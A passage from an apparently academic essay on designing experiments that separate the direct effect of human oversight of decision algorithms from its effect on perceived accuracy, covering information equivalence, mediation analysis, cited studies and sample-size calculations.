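The roles can also strengthen one another. In an experiment by Burdin and colleagues, summarised by Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, workers put in more effort when a principal gave up control than when a neutral third party did. Giving up control may look more like a favour when it comes from someone with money at stake.

Researchers can find out which role matters by removing one feature of the supervisor at a time. They can keep her anonymous, pay her a flat fee or stop her from seeing what participants do. None of these changes removes a controller's power, so the table includes removing that power as a fourth change. It gives predictions, not findings, of how each change would alter the supervisor's effect on cooperation if she mattered in only one role. If cooperation survived all four changes, the most likely remaining explanation would be that people expect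 a supervised algorithm to make better decisions, which is what organisations usually have in mind.

| What the researchers remove | If she matters as a beneficiary | If she matters as a witness | If she matters as a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her identity | Little change, since people also share with anonymous strangers | A smaller effect, since participants can't tell whether they will ever meet her | Little change, if participants still know that a human decides |
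| Her payoff | The effect disappears | No change | Penalties still work, but leniency earns less gratitude |
| Her view of the participant | No change | The effect disappears | No change if she decides in advance, but a smaller effect if she has to react to what participants do |
| Her power to decide | No change | Little change, though people may care less about an observer who can't respond | The effect disappears |

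## Why accuracy and oversight are hard to separate in experiments

Human supervision of an algorithm could make people more cooperative even if the supervisor earns nothing from their work and never sees what they do, because they may expect her to catch some of the algorithm's mistakes. Telling people about oversight therefore also changes their beliefs about accuracy.

The same thing happens in reverse. When the food bank publishes how often its scores are right, volunteers may conclude that somebody checks them, since somebody must have worked out which scores were wrong. Suppose that 40% of organisations have staff who check their algorithm, and that 60% of those organisations publish an accuracy figure, compared with 10% of the rest. Among organisations that publish one, the share with staff who check is

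(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 80%

An experimenter who meant to change only the track record would then have doubled the chance, in participants' minds, that a human is involved.

### Splitting the effect of oversight in two

The total effect of oversight on cooperation has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + *b* × change in perceived accuracy

Here *b* is how much cooperation rises with each percentage point of perceived accuracy. The direct effect is every other way oversight affects cooperation, such as making people feel that someone is accountable, or giving them a beneficiary, witness or controller to think about.

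Suppose an algorithm that assesses people's work is right 80% of the time, and the same people then play a public goods game. When they hear that a person reviews the algorithm's decisions, they assume that she catches half of its errors, which raises the accuracy they perceive from 80% to 90%. Suppose also that each percentage point of perceived accuracy adds 0.1 token to the average contribution. If oversight raises contributions by 1.5 tokens, the 10-point rise in perceived accuracy accounts for 1.0 token, and the other 0.5 is the direct effect of oversight.

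An organisation would want to know this split before hiring reviewers, because only the remaining 0.5 token requires a person. A second program that caught half of the errors could also produce the 1.0 token, provided people believed that it caught them.

The split also determines what happens as algorithms improve. With the same assumptions and a different machine, the example gives these results.

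| Machine is right | People believe final decisions are right | Tokens through accuracy | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 98% | 99% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If visible human oversight increases cooperation mainly by making an algorithm seem more accurate, it should matter less when the algorithm's track record is already good. In that case, a trial with a mediocre algorithm would exaggerate what oversight adds to a very good one. The effect of oversight should depend little on the track record if people cooperate more simply because a human is overseeing the algorithm.

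### Stating the accuracy

Experimenters might try to solve the problem by telling everyone that 80% of the final decisions are correct. But participants who also hear about a reviewer can work backwards. If the machine is right a share *x* of the time and she catches half of its errors, then

*x* + (1 − *x*)/2 = 80%, so *x* = 60%

One group imagines a machine that is right 80% of the time, while the other imagines a less accurate machine whose mistakes a person corrects. If people dislike being assessed by an inaccurate machine, the comparison will understate how useful oversight is.

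If experimenters state only the machine's accuracy, participants whose system has a human reviewer will expect better final decisions. Experimenters can state the accuracy of both the machine and the final decisions. Without a reviewer, these two figures are the same, so a supervised system can match both only if its reviewer doesn't improve accuracy, which may make her seem incompetent.

People also may not believe the figures they read. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)*, respondents tended to favour human decision-makers even when the stated performance was the same. This preference came from a subset who expected humans to do better in the real world, and a similar group preferred algorithms. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, found that people trusted algorithms a good deal compared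 with other sources of advice, even after reading that humans were just as good at the task. They may have liked algorithms for some other reason, or they may not have believed what they read about humans.

### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the general problem. In the experiments they discuss, people read different versions of a scenario and researchers compare their answers. Two versions are information equivalent if they lead people to the same beliefs about the background of the scenario and differ only in the feature under study. For each participant *i*,

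*B*ᵢ(version 1) = *B*ᵢ(version 0)

where *B* stands for her beliefs about the background. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. It makes the two groups of people alike on average, but they may still imagine different situations.

In the main experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. The description called the country a democracy for only some participants. The researchers then ran placebo tests, which look for differences where none should exist. They asked participants what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth and main religion. In the basic version, the two groups gave significantly different answers about all ten background features. Participants who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly Christian country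 allied with the United States.

Asking participants to think of the situation in general terms hardly helped. Adding details about the country's trade, alliances and military strength brought the groups' beliefs on those subjects closer, but they still disagreed about its region and religion. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the type of government. In it, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the military took over, and in the other the president survived and the country remained a democracy.

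People were less willing to attack a democracy in every version. A result can therefore hold even when information equivalence fails, but the size and cause of the effect remain uncertain.

Announcing human oversight can also lead people to think that the organisation is unusually careful, or that the algorithm must be unreliable if someone has to watch it. The second belief would offset some of the benefit. If participants in the token example decided that a supervised machine is probably right only 70% of the time, they would expect 85% of the final decisions to be correct. Accuracy would then contribute 0.5 tokens instead of 1.0.

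A lottery could prevent such guesses. Suppose the food bank has enough staff to review half of its batches of appeals and chooses them at random. Volunteers then can't infer anything about the algorithm's quality or the food bank's standards from whether their batch gets a reviewer.

Even a lottery needs careful wording. In another experiment that Dafoe and colleagues describe, participants imagined winning or losing a draw for a place in their company's day-care centre. Winners and losers formed somewhat different impressions of the company, possibly because losing suggested that there were few places. The food bank should therefore tell volunteers the odds. Volunteers who lose might also resent losing, much as Gorny and colleagues' participants gave less after an expert withheld a prediction from them.

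The lottery can't stop volunteers from expecting fewer errors in a reviewed batch, because fewer errors are a consequence of oversight, not part of the background. Dafoe and colleagues warn that researchers can introduce bias by holding a consequence constant. The imaginary machine that is right only 60% of the time is an example of that bias. An experiment therefore needs a lottery to keep the background constant and both accuracy figures to keep the consequences constant.

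### Measuring beliefs instead of randomising them

Researchers often use mediation analysis, which is easier. They ask participants how accurate they think the algorithm is, then use the answers to estimate how much of oversight's effect on cooperation comes from changing those beliefs. The weakness of this method is that researchers assign the oversight at random but not the beliefs.

A trusting person, for instance, may think well of the algorithm and also give generously to the group. Suppose people who rate its accuracy 10 points higher contribute 1.5 tokens more, 1.0 because of that belief and 0.5 because they are more trusting. The researchers would estimate *b* as 0.15 instead of 0.1, and would conclude that perceived accuracy explains all 1.5 tokens of the effect of oversight and that oversight has no direct effect.

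Careless answers cause the opposite mistake. If random errors in the accuracy ratings halve the estimate of *b* to 0.05, accuracy seems to explain only 0.5 tokens and the direct effect appears to be 1.0. The true split is the same in both cases, so researchers couldn't tell which mistake they had made, even with a large sample.

These doubts apply to the finding by Abel and colleagues that perceived effectiveness explains more of the lost writing time than perceived fairness or transparency does. They also apply, though less strongly, to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study of how fair people consider public decisions with four degrees of human involvement. Participants also rated the accuracy of each procedure from 1 to 7.

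| Procedure | Perceived accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.90 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm with high human involvement | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm with low human involvement | 5.01 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.83 | 4.64 |

After Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for perceived accuracy, the advantage of high involvement over a human alone shrank and was no longer quite significant (p = 0.063). The dislike of full automation hardly changed. The second result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a good estimate of *b*. Participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the human alone (p = 0.223), so perceived accuracy can't explain much of the gap in fairness between them.

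An organisation that already uses an algorithm would be more interested in how high human involvement compares with the algorithm alone. With high involvement, fairness ratings were 0.56 points higher and perceived accuracy was nearly 0.4 points higher. For accuracy to explain the whole difference in fairness, each extra point of perceived accuracy would have to raise fairness by about one and a half points on a scale of the same length. That seems implausibly strong, so human involvement probably also affects fairness directly.

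However, participants answered the accuracy question after the fairness question, and someone who has just called a procedure fair may be inclined to call it accurate too. Research cited by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach gives some reason to expect this. Tyler and Sevier (2014) suggest that fair procedures seem more legitimate partly because they lead to more accurate outcomes, and Wang (2018) found that information about accuracy affects how fair a procedure seems.

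If people infer accuracy from fairness and fairness from accuracy, a human supervisor could make a system seem both fairer and more accurate even if nobody thinks she catches errors. For example, a volunteer might feel that a food bank with a human reviewer treats people decently, and therefore assume that its scores are right. Mediation analysis would count this as an effect of perceived accuracy, although it began with perceived fairness.

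Mediation analysis usually needs assumptions that are at least as strong as those behind the method of Dafoe and colleagues, and harder to check, according to Dafoe and colleagues. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some participants information about the suspected mechanism and withholding it from others. If oversight added 1.5 tokens when people had to guess the final accuracy and 0.5 when they knew it, accuracy would account for 1.0 of the 1.5 tokens. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this works only if the information changes beliefs about the mechanism and nothing else.

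### Experiments that vary both

In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) randomised both the benefits of a decision and people's control over it. In the first of three experiments, 211 people in the UK imagined investing part of their income. They chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each offered an expected return of 3% or 21%, and either made the decision or left the final say to the participant. The second experiment used a real £1 investment. In the third, the algorithm or expert picked a romantic date and was right 75% or 95% of the time.

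Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how far the average rating moved toward the algorithm when the algorithm offered more.

| Decision | Larger benefit from the algorithm | Control over the algorithm's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Real investment | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
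| Imagined date | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

Schaap and colleagues suggest that control mattered more in dating because what counts as a good outcome is less clear there, and because a bad match may threaten a person's sense of identity. Another possibility is that people expected better outcomes when they had control. The 75% was the matchmaker's accuracy before the participant turned down any unsuitable dates. Most people probably think they can spot a bad date more reliably than a bad share, so a veto would seem more useful to them in dating.

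In an earlier study by the same researchers, people accepted an investment algorithm more readily if they could see its choices before it invested the money, according to AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023). It is similarly unclear whether they valued the freedom or wanted a chance to catch mistakes.

Participants in these experiments used the algorithm themselves and could veto it. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) came closer to the situation of people subject to decisions, because the humans in their scenarios were government officials. In December 2019, they gave 2,143 UK residents a series of choices between two systems for processing visas or parking permits. The algorithm's accuracy was 80%, 90% or 99%, and it made between 25% and 100% of the decision,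 with officials doing the rest. The researchers varied accuracy and the algorithm's share of the decision independently, along with other features such as cost.

Participants preferred 75% human involvement, the most on offer, for visas and for parking permits where officials had little discretion. They preferred only 25% for parking permits where officials had a lot of discretion. Accuracy and cost had larger effects than human involvement, which affected perceived fairness less than it affected which system people chose.

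The scenarios didn't give the officials' accuracy, so participants had to guess how accurate the final decisions would be. Suppose they thought that officials are right 95% of the time, and took 75% human involvement to mean that officials decide three cases in four. Final accuracy would then be

- 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 95% = 91% with the worst algorithm, up from 80% without officials
- 0.25 × 99% + 0.75 × 95% = 96% with the best algorithm, down from 99% without officials

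People who valued officials only for improving accuracy would want them to help a poor algorithm and leave an excellent one alone. Horvath and colleagues predicted that human involvement would make inaccurate systems more acceptable, but they found little evidence of this. Participants may have valued officials for something other than accuracy, although experiments often miss effects like the one predicted.

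Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, used short scenarios to compare how process and outcome affect the perceived legitimacy of firms' algorithmic decisions. Participants judged decisions with good outcomes more legitimate than those with bad ones. Notices and impact statements generally made no difference, but stronger safeguards such as an appeal process could help. Unlike a notice, an appeal can reverse a wrong decision, so the pattern fits both the idea that people want to be heard and the idea that they want fewer errors.

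None of these researchers measured cooperation, and neither did Haim and Yogev. Their paper, *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 American adults to evaluate government programmes that differed in accuracy, oversight mechanisms and human involvement. In games played for real money, Markussen and colleagues varied how often a computer made mistakes, but nobody supervised it. Gorny and colleagues, who also used such games, told only some participants about a human expert but described the same tool, with the same accuracy, to everyone.

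### A design that would separate them

In one possible game, participants would first copy out blurred text, and an algorithm would decide whether each copy was good enough to earn a payment. Before learning the result, each participant would receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a pot shared with three others whom the same system had assessed. Neither the algorithm nor its overseer would see these contributions, so a more accurate system wouldn't make contributing more profitable. The payment for copying should be small, or participants who expect to be wrongly rejected may keep tokens to make up for it.

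The overseer would receive a flat fee, and participants would know this. She would see the copied text with a code number but no names. These rules would prevent her from benefiting from the contributions or witnessing them.

Every group would have a second check, by either a person or a program, and participants would know the accuracy before and after it.

| Track record | Machine is right | Final decisions are right | Second check |
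|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 60% | 70% | A program |
| Poorer | 60% | 70% | A person |
| Better | 80% | 90% | A program |
| Better | 80% | 90% | A person |
| Better | 80% | 90% | A program, while a person reads the decisions but can't change them |

The first four groups cross track record with human oversight in a two-by-two design. Since the person and the program produce the same accuracy from the same machine, a difference in contributions between the person and program groups would be good evidence that human oversight has a direct effect. The comparison also doesn't require anyone to imagine a worse machine or a useless reviewer.

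The fifth group has a passive overseer, a person who cannot change the decision. If its members contributed as much as those with an active human reviewer, merely mentioning a person would be enough to raise contributions. If they contributed only as much as those with a program, that would suggest that people care whether a human can change the decision.

The researchers could draw lots to decide whether a person or a program checks each batch, and tell participants that the chances are equal. This would prevent guesses about why a batch has a human reviewer. Because every batch gets checked, participants would also have less reason to feel they had missed out.

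Researchers could also run the experiment without deceiving anyone by first having the machine, the program and the person assess many old texts, then picking batches in which their records match. Sele and Chugunova did something similar when they chose human estimates that were close to their model's. The figures would be true of those batches, but the instructions shouldn't present them as a measure of the reviewer's general ability.

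After contributing, participants would estimate how many of the next 20 decisions the machine would get right, and how many would be right after the second check. A small bonus for close estimates would encourage them to think about their answers. They would also say whether they thought the overseer could see their contribution, whether she gained from it, and how careful the organisation seemed. Asking these questions earlier might make participants think more about accuracy.

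Researchers should explain the size of the bonus. However, *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that researchers usually gave no reason for the amounts they paid.

The estimates would also provide a better value for *b*. Suppose the better record raised contributions by 1.2 tokens but raised perceived accuracy by only 12 points instead of the stated 20, which is plausible given how slowly Biswas and colleagues' participants changed their minds. Then *b* would be 1.2/12 = 0.1 token per point. Because the groups were assigned at random, this estimate wouldn't be biased if generous people also tended to believe the algorithm was more accurate. It would still be too high if a good record also made the organisation seem more caring.

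Two further groups would have to guess how oversight affects accuracy, as people usually do outside experiments. Both would be told that the machine is right 80% of the time, and one would also be told that a person reviews its decisions. The difference in contributions between the groups would be the total effect of oversight. Subtracting *b* times the difference in perceived accuracy would leave the direct effect. If that figure were far from the difference between a human check and a program check, at least one assumption would be wrong.

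### How many people it would take

The two-by-two design answers some questions much more cheaply than others. Suppose *N* people are divided equally among its four groups, and measure contributions in standard deviations. The main effect of oversight is the difference between everyone with a human reviewer and everyone with a program. Each average comes from *N*/2 people, so the variance of the difference is

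1/(*N*/2) + 1/(*N*/2) = 4/*N*

and its standard error is 2/√*N*.

To learn whether oversight matters less when the record is good, researchers need the interaction. This is the effect of a human reviewer with the better record minus her effect with the poorer one. It involves four averages, each from only *N*/4 people, so its variance is

4 × 1/(*N*/4) = 16/*N*

and its standard error is 4/√*N*, twice as large.

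For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Suppose a human reviewer raises contributions by 0.25 standard deviations with the poorer record and by 0.15 with the better one. The main effect is the average of the two, 0.2, and the interaction is the difference, 0.1 in size. The experiment then needs

- 4 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 784 people for the main effect
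- 16 × 2.8² / 0.1² = 12,544 people for the interaction

Detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes 16 times as many people. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, which quadruples the required sample, and halving the effect quadruples it again.

Schaap and colleagues planned for about 210 people in each experiment, which gave them a 95% chance of detecting a main effect of half a standard deviation. Detecting an interaction half that size with the same probability would have required about 3,300 people. They found few significant interactions between benefits and control, but with 210 people they would have missed all but very large ones.

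Even a main effect can require a large sample to detect. If contributions had a standard deviation of 5 tokens, the direct effect of 0.5 tokens in the earlier example would be only 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 3,100 people. The passive overseer increases the required sample because she appears in only one group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between that group and any other single group would take 392 people in each, twice the 196 per group needed for a main effect of the same size.

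Researchers can reduce the required sample sizes by having everyone play one round before they hear about the algorithm. If contributions in that round had a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them would remove about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49), and detecting the interaction would take about 6,400 people instead of 12,544. They could reduce the sample further by having each participant play with both a human check and a program check, but participants would then see the comparison and might guess what the researchers hoped to find.
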